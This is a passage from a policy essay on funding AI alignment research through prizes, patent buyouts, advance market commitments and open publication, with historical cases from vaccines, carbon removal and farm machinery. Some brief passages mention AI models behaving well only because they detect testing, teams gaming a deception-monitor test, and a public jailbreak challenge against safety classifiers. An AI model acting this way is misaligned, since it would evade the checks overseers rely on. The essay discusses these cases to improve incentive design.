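Competitors can spend far more than the prize. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent over $100 million between them pursuing the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for spaceflight. Sponsors like to quote such figures as a return on their money, but the spending is also a cost, and some of the work was probably duplicated. Williams adds that competitors may keep early findings secret to avoid helping a rival. In alignment, that could slow researchers who would have built on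 those findings.

### Paying once the invention exists

A sponsor knows more about an invention after someone has made it. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) studies a system in which the government pays innovators directly, possibly based on sales, and their inventions immediately become free to use. It concludes that patents have no fundamental advantage over such rewards, though the government needs a lot of information to set the rewards.

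A reward based on sales can go to a useless addition to a popular product. Kremer (1998) imagines in *Patent Buyouts* that General Motors attaches a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claims a reward because the car sold well. An AI developer could likewise add a trivial safety check to a popular chatbot and claim a reward because the chatbot has millions of users.

Kremer's alternative is to let an auction reveal what a patent is worth:

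1. The patent's owner asks for an auction and pays to run it.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids. Suppose the highest three are 40, 36 and 30.
3. The government offers the owner a multiple of the third-highest bid. If the multiple is 2, it offers 60.
4. The owner can refuse and keep the patent.
5. If the owner accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times in ten, say, it makes the invention free to all. One time in ten it sells the patent to the highest bidder for 36, the second-highest bid.

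Companies have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth, because occasional sales mean they may have to buy it. The multiple reflects evidence that society gains at least twice as much from research as the companies that pay for it. In the example, an expected payment of 60 would be enough to make a company risk 30 on a project with a 50 per cent chance of success.

The auction's weak point is that the patent owner could bribe bidders. If the owner paid three companies to bid 100 each, it would receive 200 instead of 60, with only a 1-in-10 chance that one of them would have to buy the patent. Using the third-highest bid means the owner must bribe three companies instead of one. Kremer also suggests rewarding whistle-blowers and capping the payment according to the product's past sales, but accepts that no rule would stop collusion completely.

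Separate bids can also overstate the combined value of inventions that work best together. Suppose two techniques are worth 2 each alone but 20 together. If bidders expect one to become free, they will bid up to 18 for the other. Bids for the two could therefore total 36, so Kremer proposes that the government buy them as a set.

He thinks the auction suits drugs and would not use it where there are few bidders or patents give little protection. Alignment has both problems, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and a rival's use of a training method is hard to prove. Paying a fixed multiple of the bids would also underpay for the most neglected techniques. If a way of detecting deceptive models were worth 1 to each of five companies and 100 to outsiders combined, its total value would be 21 times what the companies would pay, and doubling their bids would cover less than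 a tenth of it.

Kremer's main historical case may be more useful for alignment than the auction. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year, and his partner 4,000, for an early method of photography. It then made the method free everywhere except England. Within months, Daguerre's manual had appeared in a dozen languages, and others were improving the chemistry and the lenses. French records show no patent in Daguerre's name, so the government seems to have bought a secret, though Kremer describes it as buying a patent.

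A government could do the same with a secret training method. Someone trustworthy would need to examine the method before the government paid, as the scientist and politician François Arago did for Daguerre's. That would ease the difficulty Arrow described in selling information. The government could still buy the wrong method. A rival English process, which produced prints from negatives, cost money to use and lost out to Daguerre's, but later photography followed the English approach.

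### What farm machinery and software contests show

Prizes have a long history, but when the research organisation Rethink Priorities reviewed the evidence on whether they increase innovation, it found little quantitative work and too much reliance on historical anecdotes.

In the largest test, Brunt and colleagues studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual contests for farm machinery, which drew 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. The society's engineers tested the machines, sometimes on working farms. It announced most prizes a year ahead, so the economists could check whether entries and patents rose in the categories it had chosen.

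Doubling the prize money in a field was associated with about 7 per cent more entrants, and offering one more gold medal with 53 per cent more, though cash prizes offered alongside the medal may explain part of that increase. The prize money typically covered only a third of the price of one machine. Winners seem to have valued the Society's approval more than the money, because they could advertise it.

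The effect on invention is less certain. Over the whole century, the prizes had no clear effect on the number of patents. The Society might have chosen fields where inventors were already active, so the best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when it rotated prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, doubling the prize money increased patents by less than 1 per cent, while an extra gold medal increased them by 12 to 16 per cent. Inventors did not appear to be switching from other fields, but some may have delayed a patent until their field was eligible for prizes.

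A small prize can draw useful work when a computer can score the entries. Lakhani and colleagues at Harvard offered $6,000 in a two-week TopCoder contest to write software for analysing immune-system genes. In 2013 they reported more than 600 submissions, 30 of which beat a standard program from the US National Institutes of Health. The best was more accurate and about 1,000 times as fast. The contest measurably improved the software, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a prize worked better than hiring the same programmers.

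If patents are also available, prizes may mainly attract inventions with less commercial value. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by Britain's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas typically skipped the prizes and took out patents. This may be an advantage for alignment, because the techniques that customers won't pay for are the ones that most need a sponsor.

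### What alignment prizes have paid for

The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and accepted almost any new work on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the first round drew more than 40 entries, so they raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won the top award for classifying the ways a measure can stop being useful once people try to maximise it. He and David Manheim later developed the idea into a research paper.

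Interest then fell. *2017 2019 ai alignment prize*, an entry on LessWrong, reports that the four rounds received 40, 37, 12 and 10 submissions and had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners. Its listed payments add up to $60,000, but it gives the total as $50,000. The organisers named their own lack of time and the prize's lack of prestige as obstacles. The lack of prestige is significant, given how much the medals mattered to Victorian inventors.

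In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to honestly report what it knows even when people can't easily check the answer. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal in which its researchers could find no flaw, but nobody won that much. ARC then worked on its own approach, and the problem remained open. One of the winners, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, so the contest may have helped more with recruiting researchers than with solving the problem.

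The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each because no entry met their standard for the larger prizes. The contest produced a useful set of tests. However, Google researchers soon tried the 11 winning tasks on bigger models and found that performance on six of them fell at first and then recovered as models grew, so the pattern the prize rewarded was less stable than it had seemed.

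The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a contest for new safety tests, in 2024 and 2025 with money from Schmidt Sciences. The contest paid eight winners a total of $250,000. One of the three top prizes of $50,000 went to Cybench, a test of hacking ability that frontier developers have used to assess their models. This is the clearest case of an alignment prize going to something that developers adopted. But Cybench's creators published it while the contest was still open, and they might well have built it without the prize.

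| Prize | What it asked for | Paid to winners | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | Any new alignment work | $60,000 | Essays and theory, some of them influential |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Ways to get honest answers from a model | $274,000 | Partial ideas and new researchers, but no solution |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Tasks on which larger models do worse | $55,000 | 11 sets of test questions |
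| SafeBench | New safety tests | $250,000 | Eight tests, at least one in use by developers |

The four contests paid about $640,000 in all, while the Alignment Project has £27 million for grants from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners. The contests are therefore weak evidence of what a $50 million prize would do. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 across all entries, which would not cover much more than a week of a researcher's time, so the people who entered must have been interested in the problem already.

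### How a prize can reward the wrong result

The earlier example assumed that everyone would know whether the technique worked. Clancy and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet define success that clearly for AI safety. A model might behave well in every test because it is aligned, because its developer trained it on similar questions, or because it can tell when it is being tested.

A bigger prize does not remove the incentive to game the test. Suppose a sponsor offers 48 for a monitor that catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers in an official test. One team spends 30 trying to detect deception itself and has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Another spends 5 looking for quirks in how the test's deceptive answers are written and has an 80 per cent chance. The first team expects to lose 6, while the second expects to make about 33. Raising the prize to 72 improves the first team's expected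 result by 12 and the second's by about 19.

Making the requirements stricter can backfire too. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia in poor countries. The test had to be 99 per cent accurate, give a result within 20 minutes, cost less than 25 cents and be simple enough to use after two hours' training. Nobody won. Kremer objects that the rules allowed no trade-offs, so a slightly less accurate test that was far cheaper and faster would have earned nothing. A clear target can still be too hard to meet. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an 1852 offer of £1,000 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, which nobody won.

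#### Smaller targets

One way round the problem is to pay for results that people can check. Anyone can see when a safeguard fails, even though proving that it always works may be impossible. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past classifiers it had built to block questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people took part over about a week. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every level, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unknown weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had released for anyone to download.

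Such contests could also make a prize for new techniques harder to game. A sponsor could hold back part of the winner's money and pay it to anyone who broke the technique within a year. A team that relied on quirks in the test would then expect to lose more of its prize than a team with a sound method. This works only for failures that outsiders can find, so it would do less to expose a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances.

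Developers also have to want to use the technique that wins a prize. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for a more efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical requirements, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997, and it never got the prize because sales fell short. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) argue in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that a sponsor that will use the invention itself should reward a valuable idea mainly by favouring the innovator when it awards the contract to implement the idea, with cash as a supplement. A government that wanted a monitor for its own AI agents could reward the inventor of a good design this way.

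#### Letting judges decide

Judges can look beyond a test score. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society offered a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn. The judges thought none of the entries worked well enough, so they withheld the medal and gave it the next year to an improved machine. The society's judges could also reward good inventions that nobody had asked for. ARC's judges used similar discretion when they paid for promising ideas that fell short of a solution.

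Discretion makes it easier for a sponsor to avoid paying. In the 1750s John Harrison built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude, but he had to fight over Britain's £20,000 prize until 1773. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights to his cotton gin. It then stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had him arrested, before reversing course in 1804. Independent judges and money set aside in advance would reassure entrants. For alignment prizes, the judges should probably not work for a frontier developer that competes with the entrants.

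#### Rewarding work years later

A sponsor can also award a prize after a technique has proved useful. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held a contest for essays on AI risk with first prizes of $50,000, and separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament the institute had already run. A similar award for alignment could go to whichever technique from five years earlier had turned out to matter most. Nobody would have to write a test in advance. Basic research could also win, which is difficult under an ordinary prize because the discovery isn't known beforehand.

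Such awards encourage research only if people expect them. If the company in the example saw only an even chance that the sponsor would pay for a success, it would need the promise of 96 instead of 48. It would also have to finance the work for years. A foundation could build trust by making an award every year under published rules. But it would still reward a mistake if a technique appeared to work for five years and then failed on a more capable model, so such awards suit risks that become apparent fairly quickly.

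### When AI systems write the entries

AI makes it cheaper to enter a contest. If it cut the cost of the research in the example from 30 to 10, the prize needed to attract one company would fall from 48 to 8. People without a laboratory could also compete. The nine Claude agents in the April 2026 safety experiment used about $18,000 of compute, which is close to ARC's top award of $20,000.

Judging does not get faster at the same rate. At three hours of expert time each, ARC's 197 entries would have taken about 600 hours to assess, and ten times as many would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize were already short of time with 99 entries in four rounds. An AI system could do the first screening, but entrants could use AI to find out what passes the screening.

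Automatic scoring avoids the queue but makes luck and gaming bigger problems. If a worthless method has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, someone who submits 20 unrelated worthless methods has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An AI agent could produce hundreds. Sponsors could limit each team to a few attempts, then retest the leading entries on new questions and on models the teams had never seen.

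To discourage frivolous entries, the Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members a fee and returned it if the judges found the invention new, even if it won nothing. An alignment prize could ask for a deposit on the same terms, perhaps a few hundred dollars, with a waiver for students. This would cost a serious team little, but someone who submitted 500 machine-written proposals would risk losing more than most alignment prizes have paid.

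## Could a promise to buy pay for alignment research?

An advance market commitment pays a developer only as customers take up its product, so it is better than a prize at getting a technique used, but riskier for the developer. It could suit monitoring software, outside audits and secure chips, but would do little for basic alignment theory, which has no customers. The best-known commitment helped bring a pneumonia vaccine to poor countries unusually quickly, but there is no good evidence that it sped up the research.

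### What the sponsor promises

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why companies neglect vaccines for poor countries. The customers have little money, and governments may press for a lower price once a company has paid for its research and factories. This is hold-up in reverse, with the buyer taking advantage of a committed seller. Foreseeing this, a company may never develop the vaccine, or may build too small a factory.

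A sponsor can prevent this by promising a price before the company invests. The promise has six main parts.

| Part | Purpose | In the pneumococcal vaccine commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines what the sponsor will pay for | A vaccine against the strains common in poor countries |
| Subsidised price | Repays the company's investment | $7 a dose at first, half of it from the fund |
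| Quantity | Shows companies how much to produce and limits the sponsor's bill | A share of $1.5 billion in proportion to the doses promised |
| Capped later price | Keeps the product affordable when the subsidy ends | At most $3.50 a dose for the rest of a ten-year contract |
| Independent judge | Stops the sponsor from rejecting a good product to save money | A committee that ruled on each vaccine |
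| Binding contract | Stops either side from backing out | Legal agreements signed in June 2009 |

The capped price partly answers Stiglitz's objection that countries would face a monopoly price once the fund ran out. When the contract ends, though, they could still face one unless competitors have entered the market.

### A supplier with five possible customers

Suppose a startup could develop the $30 million technique from the earlier example, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It trains no models of its own, so it can earn money only by selling to the five developers. It will go ahead if

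0.5 × 5 × income per buyer ≥ 30

so it needs 12 from each buyer. The technique is worth 12 to each of them, but once the startup has spent its 30, they can hold out for a lower price. If each pays only 3, the startup can expect 7.5 and won't begin. A fund that adds 9 to each sale closes the gap. It pays 45 if the technique works and all five developers buy it, and nothing if the research fails, so its expected cost is 22.5.

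A prize for the same startup would have to be 60, because the startup would then give the technique away. The commitment costs the sponsor less because the buyers contribute 15, but the startup bears the risk that some developers won't buy. If the startup expected only three customers, the fund would have to add 17 to each sale, or 51 in all.

A commitment has its biggest advantage when developers would refuse a technique even if it were free. Suppose the startup's technique also costs each developer 15 in extra computing power. A prize of 60 would get it invented, but nobody would use it. For each adoption, a fund could instead pay the startup 12 and give the developer 3 towards its running costs. The fund would spend 75 across all five developers, and outsiders would gain 100.

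Buyers who pay part of the price themselves are less likely to choose a product that meets the specification but is no use to them. Kremer and colleagues call this a market test. A large subsidy weakens the test. A dishonest startup could secretly pay a developer 4 to buy a useless product for 3, which would leave the developer 1 better off and the startup with 8 of the fund's 9. A sponsor should therefore pay for recorded use of the product, not just for signed contracts.

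### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise a vaccine through Gavi.

The sponsors projected a need for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses secured the same share of the fund. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 lists the contracts. In March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the need, and secured $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money covered about 64 million doses, or 21 per cent of what each company would supply over ten years. For the remaining doses, the companies received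 only the capped price.

Tying the money to promised supply solved a problem with simpler designs. If the fund had just added $3.50 to every dose sold, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By the end of 2019, GSK and Pfizer had signed seven contracts for 1.65 billion doses, which used $1.238 billion of the fund. The lowest price had fallen to $2.90. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier, agreeing to provide ten million doses a year for ten years at $2 each (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries*, 2020). Two days later the donors moved the rest of the money to a COVID-19 fund (Usher, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, 2020). Other manufacturers were still developing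 vaccines, so they missed the subsidy.

Gavi's yearly purchases under the commitment grew from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019, then fell to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations (2021). By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. In 2018, 48 per cent of the target children in the eligible countries received all three doses. Gavi expected more than 225 million children to have been vaccinated by the end of 2019. Kremer and colleagues estimate that about 700,000 lives were saved.

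### How much did the commitment itself achieve?

The 700,000 figure is an estimate of the vaccine's effect, and some of those children would probably have received it without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues say they have no valid comparison group, because nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have arrived or what they would have cost. They still argue that the commitment was a good bet. At its initial price, the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved, so even a small chance of speeding up its use would have justified the money.

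The closest comparison in *Advance Market Commitments* is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, which had one. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. The two vaccines differed in other ways too, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap. Three economists who helped to design the scheme wrote the paper. *Unjournal evals Advance Market Commitments*, a post introducing outside reviews of the paper, describes its estimates as "spreadsheet empirics".

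Evaluations commissioned by Gavi reached more mixed conclusions. *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that coverage was three to four times that of two comparable vaccines at the same stage. It also said that other programmes and a strong WHO recommendation had helped, and that nobody could credit this coverage to the commitment alone.

The final evaluation for Gavi drew on interviews with 71 experts and compared the vaccine with three others. It concluded that the commitment had increased supply and probably coverage, but found no evidence that it had accelerated research on new vaccines. There were serious shortages in the first three or four years. Competition did little to lower prices, partly because the third supplier arrived late. Gavi consistently overestimated demand in its forecasts, which made manufacturers less confident. The commitment did encourage companies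 to put several doses in one vial, which reduced costs.

### Did it reward vaccines that were nearly finished?

MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that a pneumococcal vaccine already existed, so the commitment gave companies little reason to do new research. It also thinks the sponsors paid too much. They knew little about production costs when they set the price, and GSK and Pfizer lowered it by only about 15 per cent in a decade. Countries that lose Gavi's support may struggle to afford the vaccine.

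Kremer and colleagues accept that the target was close to completion. The existing vaccine covered the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for poorer countries were in late trials. They reply that the purpose of a commitment is different at this stage: to get companies to build enough factories. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents a formal model in which the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

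They argue that offering too low a price is a much worse mistake than offering too high a price, because if the companies refuse, children go without a lifesaving vaccine. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was at least a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though that threshold depends on what else the savings could buy. They concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less.

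That is a reasonable defence of the price, given what the sponsors knew. Defending the target largely means accepting the critics' point about research, and that point matters for alignment. The vaccine case is evidence that a commitment can spread a product that nearly exists, but not that it can get someone to invent a reliable detector of deceptive models.

Kremer and colleagues think more distant targets might bring larger benefits, but they give two reasons sponsors avoid them. Companies with nearly finished products lobby harder, and push for a specification that fits their own product and excludes their rivals'. Politicians also prefer results while they are still in office. If the sponsor wanted alignment tools, startups that already sell one would lobby it the most.

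### Carbon removal

Carbon removal is a better test of whether a promise to buy can help an immature technology. As with alignment, the benefits go to everyone and few customers need the product for themselves. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* says buyers had spent only $30 million on carbon removal before 2022. That year a group of companies launched Frontier, a fund that promised $925 million.

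Most of the money is for what Frontier calls offtake agreements, binding contracts to pay an agreed price for each tonne if and when the supplier removes it. Smaller "prepurchases" pay young companies in advance, so they work more like push funding.

By October 2026 the fund had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes, or roughly $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, 5 per cent of the contracted amount, and about 70 per cent of those deliveries came in the final year. Frontier warns that some of the rest may be late or never arrive. Such failures cost the buyers little under an offtake agreement, but the buyers lose any money they have paid in advance.

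Frontier seems to reach companies early. Its *Annual update 2024* (2025) says Frontier members were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases. Some of these might have found another first customer, so this doesn't prove that they needed Frontier.

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced new pledges that brought total pledges to $1.8 billion. The buyers include Google and Anthropic, so two leading AI developers already take part in a purchase commitment, though not for AI safety. Frontier also said it was unclear whether demand would grow as much as the industry needs. A purchase commitment can create suppliers that have no other customers when the money runs out.

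Frontier also chooses its suppliers one by one, while Gavi offered the same terms to any company with a qualifying vaccine. Choosing individually gives the sponsor more work and more chances to be wrong, but the sponsor doesn't have to write one specification for very different technologies. For alignment tools, that benefit could outweigh the drawbacks.

### What people have proposed for AI

Few proposals exist for promising to buy AI safety work, and they lack detail. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its funds, suggests paying experts a few million dollars to choose and value outcomes, then committing billions to pay for those outcomes. One example is a cheap security measure that skilled forecasters judge would cut the risk of model parameter theft by a set percentage. The essay mostly favours prizes, and it names no buyers, quantities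 or prices per sale. A commenter objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success.

A comment on *How to start an advance market commitment* mentions a group considering a commitment for AI safety "credits", but doesn't define a credit. Safety has no natural unit comparable to carbon removal's tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it comes from.

The most specific ideas concern secure hardware, but they offer rewards other than a promise to buy. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, outlined a tamper-resistant security module for every high-performance AI chip used in data centres. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, proposes letting chipmakers sell more freely in allied and neutral countries if they build in such features. This resembles a purchase commitment because a company earns its reward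 through sales, but the government provides access to customers instead of a subsidy.

*Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from another think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes chips that could prove how a developer trained a model, or that the model passed a safety test, without revealing the model. IFP doubts that companies will develop this technology in time by themselves. It proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million, which is push funding.

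### Which products would fit?

A purchase commitment needs a product that someone can describe in advance, test and sell more than once. The ratings below are judgements.

| Product | What a sponsor could specify | Likely buyers | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Share of planted dangerous actions it catches, number of false alarms, running cost | Developers, and businesses or governments that use AI agents | Good |
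| Outside audits | Tests to run, access to the model, independence of the auditor | Developers | Good, if someone checks the auditors |
| Secure chips | Resistance to tampering, and which facts the chip can prove | Data-centre operators and governments | Good once a prototype exists |
| Interpretability tools | Share of deliberately hidden faults it finds | Developers and auditors | Fair |
| Basic theory | Very little | Nobody | Poor |

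Monitoring software costs almost nothing to copy, so one supplier could serve every developer without building the equivalent of a vaccine factory. The subsidy would mainly have to repay research costs, where the evidence from vaccines is weakest. A sponsor might still want two or three suppliers, because monitors built in different ways are less likely to miss the same danger. But Kremer and colleagues point out that reserving money for later entrants reduces the reward for the first, so the total bill may rise substantially.

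Audits have more in common with vaccines, because supply depends on trained people and secure facilities. A sponsor could copy Gavi's formula and give an audit firm a tenth of the fund if it promised to do a tenth of the audits needed each year. But the sponsor shouldn't let developers choose their own auditor, since they might pick the most lenient. Auditors also need a way to check a developer's claims when they can't see everything. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods for this in May at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

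Secure chips need both kinds of funding. A grant could pay for the prototype, and a promise to buy could then persuade a manufacturer to put it into production. In a later report, IFP recommends that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lead a consortium with industry to build test facilities, run prizes and construct a fully verifiable data centre. That data centre would be an obvious first customer for the chips.

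Theory might be worth more than any of these products, but a new explanation of why models deceive people can't be sold by the unit, so grants suit it better. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project's first awards, which fund researchers without requiring a product.

### Who would buy, and who would judge?

Unlike the countries Gavi supports, which wanted the vaccine but couldn't afford it, frontier developers have plenty of money but may not want the product. Subsidising their purchases would be hard to defend to taxpayers, even if most of the benefit went to people outside the companies. A government could instead buy monitors for its own AI agents, or subsidise purchases by universities and small developers. It could also require large developers to use a monitor that meets the standard, which would create demand without a subsidy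 but wouldn't guarantee suppliers a particular price.

Developers could also set up their own fund, as Frontier's members did. To avoid illegal price-fixing, they could let an independent fund set the subsidy while each developer negotiated its own price.

In the vaccine case, WHO checked each vaccine's quality before the independent committee ruled on it. CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute might do the same for a monitor, using tests suppliers have not seen. A monitor is easier to test than alignment in general, because a judge can plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor catches. But *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), an account of a conference on AI governance, says evaluations and standards are not keeping up with what policymakers ask of them.

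### When the models change within months

A vaccine that works this year will probably work next year, but a monitor might fail as soon as developers release a model that reasons differently. A ten-year contract at a fixed price would therefore make no sense for a monitor. The sponsor could instead pay in installments, making each payment only if the monitor passes a test on the newest models.

In the example, the fund could divide its 9 per buyer into three yearly payments of 3. Suppose a monitor that works in the first year has an 80 per cent chance of passing each later test, and payments stop if it fails. The startup could then expect only

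3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.64 × 3 = 7.3

from each buyer, which is too little to justify the research. To bring this back to 9, the fund would have to raise each payment to about 3.7, and its largest possible bill would rise from 45 to about 55. Updating the monitor would cost extra. The sponsor pays more if the product lasts, but doesn't go on paying for one that has stopped working.

The contract would also need rules for changing the tests. Suppliers would build for old models if the tests never changed, but a sponsor who could change them freely could avoid paying by making them impossible to pass. An independent judge could update the tests within agreed limits, such as a maximum running cost and a minimum notice period. IFP wants secure updates to be part of the design because chips are harder to replace than software.

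Sponsors would also have to set up the contract faster. Gavi's sponsors pledged their money in 2007 and signed the legal agreements in 2009, and the first country introduced a subsidised vaccine in December 2010. An AI sponsor that took three years would be buying protection against models that developers had already replaced. It could save time by first agreeing on the judge, the payment rules and the total budget, then adding each product's specification later.

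## Does free publication spread techniques, and who then pays for them?

With free publication, a researcher can post a method online and other people can start using it the same day, whereas a purchase commitment needs a product, a contract and a judge before anyone benefits. Evidence from biology suggests that free access brings more people and more varied ideas into a field, especially when researchers also get the materials they need. But publication earns no income directly, so someone has to pay for the research in advance. For alignment, the funders are mostly frontier developers, one dominant charity and a few government programmes.

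### Why scientists give away what they find

Academic science gives credit to whoever publishes a discovery first, and that credit leads to jobs, promotions and further grants. A scientist who keeps a result quiet gets nothing if someone else publishes it first, so scientists have a strong reason to publish quickly. Unlike a patent owner, a scientist gains when other people use the work for free, because they cite it.

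Salaries and grants pay for research whether or not it succeeds, and researchers who succeed also earn credit. Free publication therefore depends less on generosity than it may seem to. But researchers advance their careers much more by producing new results than by checking old ones, tidying up code or answering other teams' questions, and a technique often needs all of that work before anyone else can use it.

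### Why a company might publish too

Researchers who want scientific credit may prefer an employer that lets them publish. Google DeepMind's recent experience partly fits this. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki that show DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa falling from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. They also show that, worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026.

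Current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A quarter of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Both companies keep many of their methods secret, so the freedom to publish can't have been the only thing leavers wanted.

Publication can also help a company's reputation. A regulator has little reason to believe a developer's claim that its secret monitor works well, but outside experts can test a published one. If other companies adopt the method, it may become part of an official standard that its inventor already meets. Outsiders may also improve the method at no cost to the company.

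A developer may even gain when a rival becomes safer, because an accident at one company can drive away customers and bring stricter rules for all of them. Suppose an accident at any one company in the earlier example would cost each of the others $30 million. The technique cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, so each rival that adopts it saves the finder an expected $3 million, or $12 million if all four do.

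The finder would publish if secrecy were worth less to it than that, which is plausible for a technique that customers never notice. If the technique attracted customers, and keeping it from each rival were worth 15, the finder would keep it secret.

However, a developer willing to publish the techniques it has could still decide not to look for the next one. It would gain 12 from using the new technique and 12 from its rivals' use, a total of 24, but finding the technique costs 30. A grant of a little over 6, on condition that the company published, would make the research worth funding.

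After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear power companies saw how much they depended on one another. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate their plants and share lessons from them. Much of that information goes only to members, so fear of rivals' accidents can lead companies to share information among themselves instead of publishing it freely.

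### What happened when engineered mice became free

The best test of open access comes from laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice: Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch a gene on or off in chosen tissues, and Onco mice, which were prone to cancer. Academics needed a costly licence to use them, had to report to DuPont every year and could owe it royalties on later discoveries.

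In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont that removed these conditions for research at nonprofit institutions. Afterwards, a scientist only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. It followed 2,171 kinds of mice, each first described in a paper. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite that paper, so citations are a fair record of use. The study compared the 130 mice covered by the agreements with the other 2,041, which were made using methods whose terms had not changed.

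In an earlier version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) found that citations of the newly opened mice rose by 30 per cent relative to the others, with the effect growing from 22 per cent in the first three years to 43 per cent later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among those who had could have been due to chance. The new papers also covered new subjects. Keywords that had never appeared with a mouse before rose in number by 26 per cent, while familiar ones did not increase.

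The size of the effect depends on the method. Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), show that allowing for different trends in the two groups reduces the immediate increase to about 15 per cent, which is only weakly significant. Citations then grew by about a further 5 per cent a year.

On a standard argument for patents, scientists should have created fewer new mice after the agreements, because other people could use them so easily. The 2016 version found no such fall. But most of these scientists worked on public grants, and DuPont's patents had never earned them money. The result doesn't show that someone would have invented Cre-lox itself without the hope of a patent. Murray and colleagues leave open how to pay for the original discovery, and mention public funding and patent buyouts as possibilities.

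The agreements also covered only nonprofit research, so DuPont could still charge companies. An AI developer could likewise make a patented technique free for universities and charge its rivals. That would probably bring in new researchers, as it did with mice, but would do less for safety because the rivals train the most powerful models.

### Permission is not enough

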